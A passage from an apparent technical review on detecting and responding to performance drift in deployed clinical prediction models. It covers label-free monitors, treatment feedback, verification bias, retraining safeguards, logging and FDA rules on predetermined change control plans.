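D3M's advantage is that it can avoid raising an alarm when a change does no harm. In a third experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later half-year periods. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Performance fell clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the drop. The hospital data therefore support D3M mainly as a way to avoid needless investigations.

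### Why no label-free method detects every concept drift

Confidence and disagreement depend only on the inputs and the model, so, like input tests, they can detect pure concept drift only by chance.

In the ten-patient example, suppose a new strain of an infection makes patients I and J ill without changing their inputs. The model then detects only three of six cases. Its sensitivity falls from 75% to 50%, but the estimate based on its confidence stays at 68%.

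A better algorithm or a larger sample cannot solve this problem, because the missing information is in the outcomes. Label-free methods have to assume that this information does not matter. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that D3M works assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how images are acquired. Concept drift sometimes comes with a change in the inputs, and that change may cause a label-free method to raise an alarm.

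Other changes can also make these methods fail. If sepsis becomes twice as common, a model may underestimate everyone's risk, and an accuracy estimate based on those risks will be wrong too. BEACON's outdated lactate results are a different problem. The model gave some patients a risk of 0.01 shortly before their circulation failed, and a confidence-based estimate would count each of those predictions as 99% likely to be right.

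Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of D3M. If the plausible versions disagree with the main model at least as much on familiar patients as on new ones, D3M detects a harmful change hardly more often than it raises a false alarm, however many patients it checks. A more accurate main model makes this less likely.

Label-free methods are therefore most useful for deciding which cases experts should review first. The team still needs outcomes for a random sample of patients to find out whether the model is accurate.

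### When treatment changes the outcome

Even prompt and complete outcomes can mislead, because successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of follow-up care that prevents a predicted return to hospital.

A model's effect on outcomes matters for monitoring because its size depends on how often staff act on the model. Suppose a model flags 200 patients at discharge, 80 of whom would return within 30 days without extra care, and a follow-up appointment halves a patient's risk of returning.

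| Flagged patients given an appointment | Patients who return | Apparent share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40% |
| 25% | 70 | 35% |
| 75% | 50 | 25% |

The model is the same in every row. If staff gradually come to trust it, a CUSUM chart of correct flags will eventually raise an alarm even though the model has not changed. The chart can also show an improvement when the model gets worse. If the model declines so that only 30% of flagged patients would return without extra care, and staff stop arranging appointments, the apparent share of correct flags rises from 25% to 30%.

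Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) studied this readmission problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. They point out that when clinicians tend to treat high-risk patients, the share of flags that are correct looks too low and the share of unflagged patients who stay well looks too high.

Researchers simulated a sudden change in patients' risk in 12 situations and compared several CUSUM charts. A chart that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, but partly because the share of correct flags had already dropped when the model came into use. In some other situations, this chart was among the slowest. A hospital could not rely on the chart because it would not know in advance which situation it was in.

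### Using the patients who were not treated

The simplest remedy is to monitor only patients who did not get the extra treatment, because the model's alert did not change their outcomes. But these patients are not typical, since most have low predicted risks and doctors may have judged the others less ill than their scores suggested.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this approach can still be valid if the team compares patients with the same predicted risk. One of two assumptions must also hold:

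- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded facts, those whom doctors treated would have had the same outcomes without treatment as those whom they did not treat.
- The two groups differ, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

The second assumption is weaker and often more realistic. For example, the true risk among patients with a score of 40% may be 40%, but only 30% of the untreated patients deteriorate because doctors treat the sickest. If the true risk rises to 50% and the bias stays at 10 points, the rate among the untreated rises to 40%. The chart still shows the 10-point rise, although it underestimates the risk itself.

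The assumption fails if doctors change how they choose whom to treat. In one simulation, patients' risks changed at the same moment that doctors began to give more weight to a factor missing from the records. The chance of detecting the change in risk fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely.

Too much trust in the model can delay the alarm. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any untreated patients are left in that group. In the simulations, the delay was substantial when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

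Feng and colleagues also applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and they counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring of the locked model began in December 2019 with a permitted false-alarm risk of 20%. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the researchers could not identify the cause from the alarm alone.

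They then retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the incoming records for training and 60% for monitoring. The chart detected no change in calibration, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.63, which is still weak. The two sets of records must be separate because the chart's stated false-alarm rate no longer holds if an outcome influences the next version of the model and also enters the chart.

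### Adjusting for treatment

To estimate the share of correct flags, and not just detect a change in it, a team can give the untreated patients more weight. In the readmission example where 75% of the 200 flagged patients are treated, 50 are untreated, and 20 of those return. Each untreated patient had a one-in-four chance of going untreated, so each counts as four. The estimate is 80 returns among 200 patients, or 40%, which is correct.

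The weights are right only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors arranged appointments for patients who seemed confused, and nobody recorded the confusion, the untreated patients will be healthier than the treated ones in a way the weights don't correct for. The team cannot tell from the data whether such a factor is missing. Before monitoring starts, the team also has to learn how clinicians use the model, which Feng and colleagues propose to do in a separate study after the model's release.

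Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. If staff treat 98% of the 200 flagged patients, only four remain untreated, and each must represent 50 patients. One more readmission among those four would raise the estimate by 25 percentage points. This problem tends to grow as a model becomes more accurate, because doctors have more reason to follow it.

Feng and colleagues (2023) also tested a chart that avoids these weights. It checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup, given the treatment each patient received. They found it consistently the best at detecting changes among the methods that allowed for treatment, and consider it a reasonable choice for the readmission model. The chart still assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. Its result is also harder to explain to clinicians than a fall in the share of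 correct flags, and it can raise an alarm about a small subgroup in which the model was never well calibrated.

### When only flagged patients get a definitive test

A diagnostic alert often determines who gets the test that would confirm the disease, even though it may not change the disease itself. The resulting error in measured accuracy is called verification bias. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 10,000 scans, and biopsies of all the flagged patients find 500 cancers. The software misses cancer in another 90 patients, but only ten of them return with symptoms before the hospital calculates sensitivity. Sensitivity appears to be 500/510, or 98%, when it is really 500/590, or 85%.

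The same bias hides a decline in sensitivity. If the software later misses 180 of the 590 cancers and 20 of those patients return, its apparent sensitivity is 410/430, or 95%, although its true sensitivity has fallen to 69%.

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged patients. If experts re-examine 300 of the 9,000 and find three missed cancers, the estimate for the whole group is 90 missed cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 260, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 66% to 96%. Combining several months of reviews narrows the range. So does reviewing more of the patients just below the threshold, as long as the team accounts for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

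Random review works only if reviewers can recognise the disease from the existing record. If diagnosis requires a biopsy, testing a random sample would expose mostly healthy people to pain and risk, which few ethics committees would accept for routine monitoring. A second reading of the scans is harmless, but it misses cancers that no reader can see. Random review also cannot correct for treatment that prevented an outcome.

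### Withholding alerts from some patients

Random assignment avoids most assumptions about why doctors treated one patient and not another. The hospital calculates a risk for everyone but withholds a small, random share of the alerts. Because the alerts are withheld at random, comparing the two groups shows what the alerts changed. Outcomes in the patients without alerts show how accurate the model is under usual care.

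Withholding alerts is ethically difficult because the alerts are meant to prevent harm. Suppose the model raises 1,000 alerts a year and each alert lowers the patient's risk of deterioration from 40% to 20%. Withholding 5% of alerts would affect 50 patients, and ten more of them would deteriorate as a result. Despite that harm, the hospital's estimate of the risk without an alert would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points after a year.

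Withholding alerts is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, as in BEACON's randomised trial, or when they lead to treatment with serious side effects. Feng and colleagues mention withholding recommendations only where it is ethical. A hospital could withhold them only for patients just above the threshold, but it would then learn little about those at the highest risk. It could also randomly vary how strongly the software encourages staff to act, while still showing the risk score in every case.

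Data from random assignment do not always speed up detection. In Feng and colleagues' readmission simulation, they helped when the change affected outcomes among patients given a follow-up appointment, but slowed detection when it affected outcomes among patients not given one. Random assignment had moved patients from the group without appointments to the group with them.

A hospital may first want to know whether its model changes outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a procedure that intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. The answer can become outdated as staff change how they use the model, so the paper also describes a version for repeated monitoring. If the answer is no, ordinary charts of the recorded outcomes are adequate, as long as the hospital also checks unflagged patients.

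### Tests with stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should consist of formal statistical tests whose error rates the hospital states in advance. They describe current practice as manual, occasional and reactive, and cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Stating the error rate lets a hospital know how often to expect a false alarm and lets an outsider repeat the analysis. It also gives staff a shared basis for judging whether a falling graph means anything, which they might otherwise disagree about.

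Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. If the first test finds a significant change in the data, the team runs the performance test. If performance has fallen too far, the team identifies the affected patients, collects more labels for them and recalibrates the model. Separating the tests keeps a harmless change in the data from counting as a failure of the model. But if the first stage uses only label-free tests, pure concept drift will never trigger the second. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift in the first stage, and that test needs outcomes.

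The main practical objection is the number of labels required. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 85% at release and the hospital tolerates a fall of five points. The hospital tests the model on 200 patients who have the disease, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true sensitivity is exactly 80%. The measured sensitivity must then be below about 75% to raise an alarm. If the true sensitivity has fallen to 75%, the test detects this only about 55% of the time, or about 24% with 50 patients.

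The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is still accurate. The hospital could instead require proof that sensitivity is above 80%, but with 200 patients, a model that still had its original sensitivity of 85% would fail this test about 45% of the time. Stating both error rates lets the hospital see this problem before choosing a test, but does not remove it.

Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are scarce, that tests on data with many variables can have little power, and that some assumptions cannot be verified. They suggest checking results in stages and choosing the most informative cases to label. The analysis then has to account for repeated testing and a sample that is no longer random.

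The tolerance τ has to be chosen on clinical grounds. A fall of five points may be acceptable for a model that predicts missed appointments but not for one that detects bleeding in the brain. The stated error rate holds only if the test's assumptions do. A test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms if doctors start to follow the model more often, because this changes the outcomes even though the model is the same. Before relying on the stated rate, a hospital should therefore check how staff use the alerts and which patients get a definitive diagnosis.

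## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding whether to retrain

A scanner update, a new treatment guideline and a batch of wrong labels can all set off the same alarm. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that real drift and corrupted data can look alike on a monitor that tracks only the error rate. Retraining on corrupted data would spread the errors, so the team has to look for the cause before it changes the model.

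### What to do after an alarm, in order

1. Stop automatic updates, hold new records in quarantine, and save the current model, its recent inputs and the logs. If the fault could soon harm patients, suspend the model now.
2. Check the data pipeline, the software that carries data from the hospital's systems to the model.
3. Find the date on which the change began.
4. Split the results by site, device and patient subgroup.
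5. Have experts re-label a sample of records from before and after that date.
6. Run the current and previous versions of the model on the frozen test set.
7. Decide on the most likely cause, and write down the evidence for and against it.

The team should check the pipeline early because the check is quick and a fault there would distort every later step. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that technical faults can make a model that is still accurate appear to decline. For example, a system update may retire a database field that the model still reads. The team should look for empty fields, wrong units and values that have stopped changing. Some values legitimately stay the same for long periods, so Sadeghian and colleagues compare each run of identical values with the longest run in clean data.

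The change usually began before the alarm, by several months in the case of Clalit's new test kit. Once the team knows roughly when the change began, it can search the records of software updates, new equipment and revised guidelines. The entry closest to that date may not be the cause. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied seven Toronto hospitals, two of which switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage in February 2015. Their monitor detected no shift from the new test, but it did detect shifts at another hospital, where the number of orders for two other blood tests had changed.

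Splitting the results by patient group shows who is affected and can separate a change in the patients from a change in how well the model works for them. In an invented example, a model is wrong for 10% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients, and the two groups are equal in size, so the overall error rate is 15%. A year later, 70% of the patients are older and the overall error rate is 19.8%. The change in ages alone would have raised it to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, which accounts for 2 points of the increase. The other 2.8 points arose because the error rate among older patients rose from 20% to 24%, so those are the patients to investigate.

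Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, turn this calculation into a series of statistical tests called SHIFT. Experts first choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance that would matter. The software tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost at least that much performance, either because its inputs changed or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. If so, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the loss, and lists every explanation that the data do not rule out. With a small sample, the tests can rule out few explanations, so the list may be long, and a person still has to check it.

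Reviewers who re-label the records should see those from before and after the change in mixed order, without dates. If they find 4 wrong labels in 200 earlier records and 22 in 200 later ones, labelling has probably got worse. Reviewing only the later records could not show this. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a similar staged diagnosis, but they check performance first and labels last. Checking labels earlier seems safer, because any measure of performance depends on them.

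The frozen test set shows whether the model itself is at fault.

| Result on the frozen test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The current version scores lower than it did at release | Someone changed the software, its settings or the test files, since a fixed model should give the same answers to the same inputs |
| The current version scores lower than the previous one | A recent update damaged the model |
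| Both versions score as they did before | The model is intact, and the patients, measurements or labels have changed |

### Signs of each cause

| Cause | When it begins | Where it appears | What re-labelling finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment change | On the day of an update or replacement | One machine, laboratory or site | Labels are correct |
| Population change | Gradually, or suddenly in an epidemic | Ages, diagnoses and referrals, on all machines | Labels are correct |
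| New clinical practice | When a guideline takes effect, then spreading as staff adopt it | Tests, treatments or definitions | Labels fit the new definition but may not fit the old one |
| Label error | With a new labeller, text extractor or code | Records from one source of labels, while inputs look normal | Many labels are wrong |
| Feedback | After the model's release, or when staff start to follow it more often | Patients with alerts | Labels are correct, but treatment changed the outcomes |
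| Tampering | At any time | One account or contributor, or records with a shared pattern | Labels may be wrong, or correct in cases chosen to mislead |

Several of these signs overlap. A new scanner may start operating in a clinic with older patients, so the equipment and the population change on the same day. Comparing patients of the same age on the old and new scanners helps separate the two effects. When a test kit changes, measuring the same blood samples with the old and new kits is even better, because the patients are then identical.

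Feedback can look like new clinical practice because both change treatment. If outcomes changed only among patients with alerts, feedback is more likely. If they also changed among similar patients without alerts, or on wards that do not use the model, a new practice is more likely.

The edit log may show who changed a wrong label and when, but a change made from a legitimate account could still be tampering rather than clerical error. A loss of performance may also have more than one cause. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose alerts simultaneously change patients' condition, the tests doctors order and the relation between inputs and labels. They regard working out how much each cause contributes as an unsolved problem. The team should keep the new records out of training until it can rule out contamination.

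### How urgent the problem is

The MHRA's expert group proposes judging the risk from drift by four factors. Velocity is the speed and direction of the change. Magnitude is its size, which a team can express as a loss of AUROC, a calibration error or the number of patients whose care would differ. Cause is the most plausible explanation for it, and impact covers harm to patients, unfairness to particular groups, legal duties and extra work.

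The table applies them to two examples. The first is the mammography software update in Grampian, treated as if the screening service had been using the AI system. The second is an invented model that predicts hospital readmission in a district with an ageing population.

| Consideration | Sudden: mammography update | Gradual: ageing population |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Overnight on each machine, towards more recalls | Over six years, towards risks that are too low |
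| Magnitude | Roughly 200 more recalls per 1,000 women | 13.2% of patients return, against 12% predicted |
| Cause | New software version, recorded in the image metadata | Patients over 80 have risen from 20% to 30% of the total |
| Impact | Needless tests and anxiety, and too much work for the clinic | 24% of patients over 80 return, against 20% predicted, so some miss follow-up care |
| Response | Stop using the system on updated machines, then reset their threshold | Recalibrate at the next planned update, and monitor patients over 80 separately |

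The sudden change needs a fast response but only a small correction to the system. The gradual change looks minor on average, but all of the error falls on patients over 80. Rotalinti and colleagues note that even a clinically small drift can raise legal questions when it disadvantages a group protected by equality law.

They advise setting a warning limit and a higher action limit in advance, based on the harm an error could cause. A model that detects strokes needs tighter limits on missed cases than one that predicts missed appointments. An unexpected improvement is also worth investigating, since it may come from feedback.

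### Choosing a response

| Response | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | A unit, code or test changed, and the team knows how to convert the new values | A wrong conversion affects every patient |
| Reset the threshold | The model still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | The risks it displays remain wrong |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | Outcomes that treatment changed distort the correction |
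| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and the new labels are sound | Forgetting, or learning from contaminated records |
| Roll back | A recent update caused the problem | The earlier version may be out of date |
| Suspend | Serious harm is possible, or no safe version is available | Patients lose any benefit from the model |

Correcting the input is usually the best choice when possible, because the tested model stays the same. The intensive care unit in Bern had to do this in 2024, when the hospital changed its data management system. According to Noori and colleagues, the BEACON team rewrote the mapping between the hospital's data and the model's inputs. The team tested the models on past patients from the new system, then ran them silently for a short period before doctors saw any alerts.

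Recalibration replaces each predicted risk with one that better matches recent outcomes. Suppose patients with predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 40% actually deteriorate in 15%, 30% and 60% of cases. The team can leave the model unchanged and multiply its predicted risks by 1.5. When the correction isn't a simple multiple, a common method is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the predicted risk rises. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which concerns loans, fits such a curve to one year's outcomes and applies it to the next year's predictions. Recalibration never reverses the order of two patients' risks, so it cannot repair a model that ranks patients badly.

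Recalibration can do as much damage as retraining when alerts have changed the outcomes. In the earlier feedback example, recalibration would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 20% and stop the alerts that were protecting patients.

Rolling back, or returning to an earlier version of the model, works only if the team has kept that version together with its threshold, its calibration and the software that prepares its inputs. A locked model that has never been updated has no earlier version. An old version may not be able to read data from a new laboratory system. Rolling back also cannot help when real-world conditions have changed, because the old version's training data reflect the new conditions even less than the current model's do.

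If only one scanner is affected, the hospital can suspend the model for that scanner and keep using it elsewhere. Staff need to know that the model is off, or they may be reassured by the absence of alerts.

### When retraining helps and when it does harm

In the next invented example, a model has learned that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of results have a disease. The recorded rate then changes, either because a new, broader definition of the disease covers 60% of these patients or because a faulty text extractor begins to miss a third of the cases.

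| | New definition | Faulty extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rate now | 60% | 40% |
| Rate in the new records | 60% | 27% |
| Learned from new records only | 60%, correct | 27%, too low |
| Learned from equal numbers of old and new records | 50%, too low | 33%, too low |

After a definition changes, the old labels are out of date, and the team has to replace or remove them. If the alarm comes from a faulty extractor instead, the team should keep the old labels. Mixing old and new records, the usual protection against forgetting, is a mistake in both cases because it leaves incorrect labels in the training data.

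Subasri and colleagues argue for adapting models to real change. They used records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, a period that included the first wave of COVID-19. Each day, they used MMD to compare the model's outputs for the last 14 days with its outputs on earlier data, and they updated the model if the difference was significant.

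Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals or keeping the model locked during the pandemic. But the size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the locked model. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the locked model could have scored at most 0.56, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups the paper describes.

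The study was also a simulation on past records, so the model's predictions did not affect anyone's care and could not create a feedback loop. Subasri and colleagues did not test what happens when contaminated records cause a shift. A monitor that automatically triggers retraining would do so for a corrupted batch just as it would for a pandemic. The researchers list feedback loops, overfitting and forgetting among the risks of continual learning. In their experiments, training for longer at each update caused forgetting, and adding more data from community hospitals made the model worse at teaching hospitals.

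Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, measured forgetting on a larger scale. They trained a language model on ten collections of biomedical text, one after another, for tasks such as answering questions and finding drug interactions, and repeated this in eight orders. The table gives the average final accuracy across all ten tasks, with the lowest and highest averages among the eight orders.

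| Training method | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Simply train on each new collection | 29% | 19–36% |
| Limit changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks (EWC) | 48% | 41–56% |
| Mix in stored examples from earlier tasks (replay) | 60% | 58–64% |
| Add a separate small module for each task (adapters) | 72% | 72–73% |
| Train on all ten collections together | 76% | 75–77% |

Changing only the order of the collections could change the result of simple training from 19% to 36%, so one successful sequence of updates is weak evidence that a method is safe. The results also depended on the model. GEM, a method that uses stored examples to block updates that would worsen performance on earlier tasks, reached 69% with the original model but only 38% with another small model.

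These figures probably overstate the danger for a typical clinical model, because each new collection brought a different task, whereas a sepsis model keeps predicting sepsis. Adapters avoid forgetting by giving each task its own module, which would suit separate hospitals better than gradual change within one hospital. The results are still a good reason to test every retrained model on data from earlier patients. *TRACE* (2026) recommends this too, because when a model is retrained for a new population, its behavior on the original one can change unpredictably, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

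### Safeguards before a new model takes over

Sadeghian and colleagues propose three conditions for retraining. A monitor must have detected drift, at least 70% of the records in the planned training period must have labels, and the model's accuracy must have fallen by a set amount. They measure that fall against the model's accuracy in an earlier period, ending some time before the estimated start of the drift, because the records just before it may already be affected. If drift is detected but another condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

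A retrained model then goes through a two-stage trial, handling a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old model is kept as a backup. The test for replacing the old model uses only the cases where exactly one of the two is right, and the test statistic must exceed 1. If the new model is right in 36 such cases and the old one in 24, the statistic is (36 − 24)/√60 = 1.55, which passes that limit but falls short of the 1.64 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If corrupted inputs appear during the trial, the system returns to the old model and blocks retraining until the inputs have been clean for 200 records in a row or a time limit expires.

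A hospital should use a stricter limit. It can run the new model silently on every patient and compare its predictions with the current model's, instead of exposing a fifth of its patients to an unproven model. However, this won't show how staff respond to the new predictions.

The evidence for the full procedure is mixed. On 13 streams of non-medical data, it retrained too early, before any real drift had begun, only an eighth to a third as often as a system that retrained after alarms. But when the penalty for retraining was small, simpler systems that frequently retrained did better, even on the stream designed to test corrupted data. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. The penalty is unlikely to be that small in hospitals, because each retraining requires labels, tests and approval. Even so, the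 experiments do not establish that these safeguards would improve results in a hospital.

### What the team must have logged

Most of this investigation requires a record of what the model did at the time. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a protocol that creates a record with nine fields each time a model runs.

| Field | What it contains | Use after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time and a unique identifier | Date the change |
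| Model | Name and version | See whether the change began with an update |
| User | Person or program that ran the model | Find a new ward or workflow |
| Target | Usually the patient | Split results by subgroup and trace affected patients |
| Inputs | Data the model received | Find missing or altered measurements |
| Internal artifacts | Confidence scores and intermediate steps | See how the model reached its answer |
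| Outputs | What the user saw | Count alerts and rerun past cases for comparison |
| Outcomes | Later treatment and results | Measure accuracy and look for feedback |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Find problems that staff had noticed |

Outcomes and feedback can be added to the record months later. The protocol does not track individual training records, so the team also needs dated versions of its datasets. It needs a calendar of changes to equipment, software and guidelines as well.

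Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places, and the results show that a hospital's choice of what to log limits which errors it can later find. In Bern, the system stored every prediction, whether or not an alarm sounded, which is how the researchers found the missing alarms. The tetanus project in Ho Chi Minh City created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the researchers cannot tell from its 3,406 records how often the model gave a low probability to a patient who was getting worse.

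In New York, the log of no-show predictions included whether anyone had changed the appointment after booking. The model overestimated the no-show rate by 9.6 percentage points for changed appointments, but by only 3.2 points for the others. This suggests that the model gives too much weight to such changes, which is a more specific lead than poor calibration overall.

In the fourth trial, in San Diego, researchers logged 3,766 answers from a language model that read the charts of 60 patients to report on the quality of sepsis care. When they asked the same question about the same patient repeatedly, the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time when the question was whether the patient had an infection. A team that reruns such a model after an alarm should expect some answers to change by chance, and answers that stay the same may still be wrong.

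The trials lasted from three to ten months, and none involved a contaminated update or a rollback. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are often recorded in other systems and that a log cannot prove an alert caused a doctor's action. Storing only high-risk cases saves space but can hide slow failures among ordinary cases. Noori and colleagues suggest full logging during pilots and after updates, and sampling at other times. A record can also save space by pointing to data in the hospital's database instead of copying them, as in Bern. If someone later corrects the database, the pointer may lead to a value the model never saw, so the database must also keep old values.

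### Removing bad records and rebuilding the model

Suppose a hospital retrains a model on the first of each month. On 20 June, the team discovers that a text extractor installed on 3 March has been mislabelling reports. The 1 March dataset had 20,000 records. Another 4,000 have arrived since, and the extractor labelled 900 of them.

1. The team marks all 900 records as suspect, including those whose labels look plausible, and moves them to quarantine.
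2. It lists everything that used them. The models of April, May and June are affected, and so are any thresholds, calibration curves, test sets and monitoring baselines that include these records.
3. It tests the model of 1 March on recent patients with verified labels. If the result is acceptable, the hospital returns to that model. If not, it suspends the model.
4. It builds a new dataset from the 20,000 clean records and the 3,100 unaffected new ones. The 900 can return once people have corrected their labels.
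5. It retrains from the March model or from the beginning. Continuing from the June model is risky, because further training on clean data may not remove everything that model learned from the bad labels.
6. It tests the new model on the frozen and recent test sets, and separately on the kinds of patients whose reports the extractor mislabelled.
7. It runs the new model silently before release, then restarts monitoring with a clean baseline.

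The stored information about where records came from lets the team keep 3,100 of them. Without it, the team would have to set aside everything that arrived after 1 March. It may have to do so anyway after tampering, because an intruder who altered 900 records may have altered others. If nobody knows when the tampering began, the last version that seems clean may contain altered records, so the team has to audit older versions too.

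Rebuilding the model does not help patients who have already received wrong scores. The team can run the corrected model on the logged inputs from April to June and list the patients whose advice would have been different. Clinicians should first review the patients flagged only by the corrected model, since some may still need a test or treatment.

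## What regulators require and what manufacturers and hospitals do

Most of the safeguards described so far are good practice rather than legal duties. If a maker breaks the law, a regulator can take its device off the market. Guidance explains what a regulator expects, but a maker can use another method that satisfies the law. Proposals don't bind anyone. The table sorts the main documents as they stood in December 2026.

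| | Binding law | Guidance | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Device law, including its section on PCCPs; rules on quality systems and incident reports | PCCP guidance (final, August 2025); lifecycle guidance (draft, January 2025) | FDA discussion paper on generative AI (August 2026); Senate draft bill |
| European Union | Medical device regulations; the AI Act, whose high-risk duties do not yet apply to devices | Questions and answers on how the two fit together (2025) | Changes to how the AI Act treats devices (2025) |
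| United Kingdom | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with stricter surveillance rules in Great Britain since June 2025 | PCCP principles agreed with the US and Canada (2023) | Reforms for software and AI |

### What a PCCP allows

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer ask once, in advance, for permission to make a series of specified changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, dates the first such plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

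A plan has three parts. The examples in the table are for an invented sepsis model.

| Part | What the maker describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change | Retrain on new records from the same hospitals, at most twice a year, to improve sensitivity |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | Test on 2,000 sequestered patients; release only if sensitivity is at least 80% and specificity at least 85% |
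| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | Retraining may cause forgetting, so also test on patients from earlier years |

If a retrained version reaches 83% sensitivity and 86% specificity, and passes the test on earlier patients, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If sensitivity is only 78%, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The plan does not cover extending the model to children. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a maker needs a new submission when a change is outside the plan or cannot meet its methods and acceptance criteria. The maker also can't lower the minimum to 75% so that the failed version passes, because that would change the plan the FDA authorised.

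Ballard Spahr describes suitable changes as specific, limited and verifiable. Examples are higher measured performance, compatibility with more kinds of input, and better results for a defined group of patients. "Improve the model as new data arrive" would be too vague.

The FDA does not rule out automatic updates. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the maker must say whether each change will be made automatically or will need a person to act or decide. The maker must also say how often it expects to make changes and whether they will be the same everywhere, and it must justify any differences between hospitals or patients. A maker could therefore propose a device that retrains itself, but it would have to convince the FDA in advance that the automatic tests would stop a bad version. The maker would also need to protect the test set from the incoming data,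 because the AEGIS rules caught a corrupted batch only because the test records were clean.

An authorised plan sets legal limits on what the maker can change without returning to the FDA. The August 2025 guidance covers all three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo review for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices.

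### The draft guidance on drift and poisoning

At the start of October 2026, the FDA had still not finalized its January 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of a device. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

Under the draft, a manufacturer that relies on monitoring to control the risk from drift should describe how it will detect a change in performance, investigate the cause, correct the device and inform users. The FDA treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat. It also warns that attackers could shift the data a device receives to make the device less accurate.

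The binding rules fit drift less well. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the US quality system regulation, a change to the design of a released device triggers new verification. A scanner update at a hospital does not change the design of an AI product that reads the scans, so the manufacturer could follow its change procedures perfectly and never retest the product on the new images.

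### What the FDA is asking about generative AI

A generative AI device produces open-ended output, such as a draft report or an answer to a patient's question. It is often built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

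Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring that the FDA is considering:

- The maker periodically repeats the device's original tests and compares the results with limits set in advance.
- Clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The maker looks for a decline caused by changes in the patients, the data environment or parts of the underlying model.

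The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency recognises that it would have to evaluate the supervisors too.

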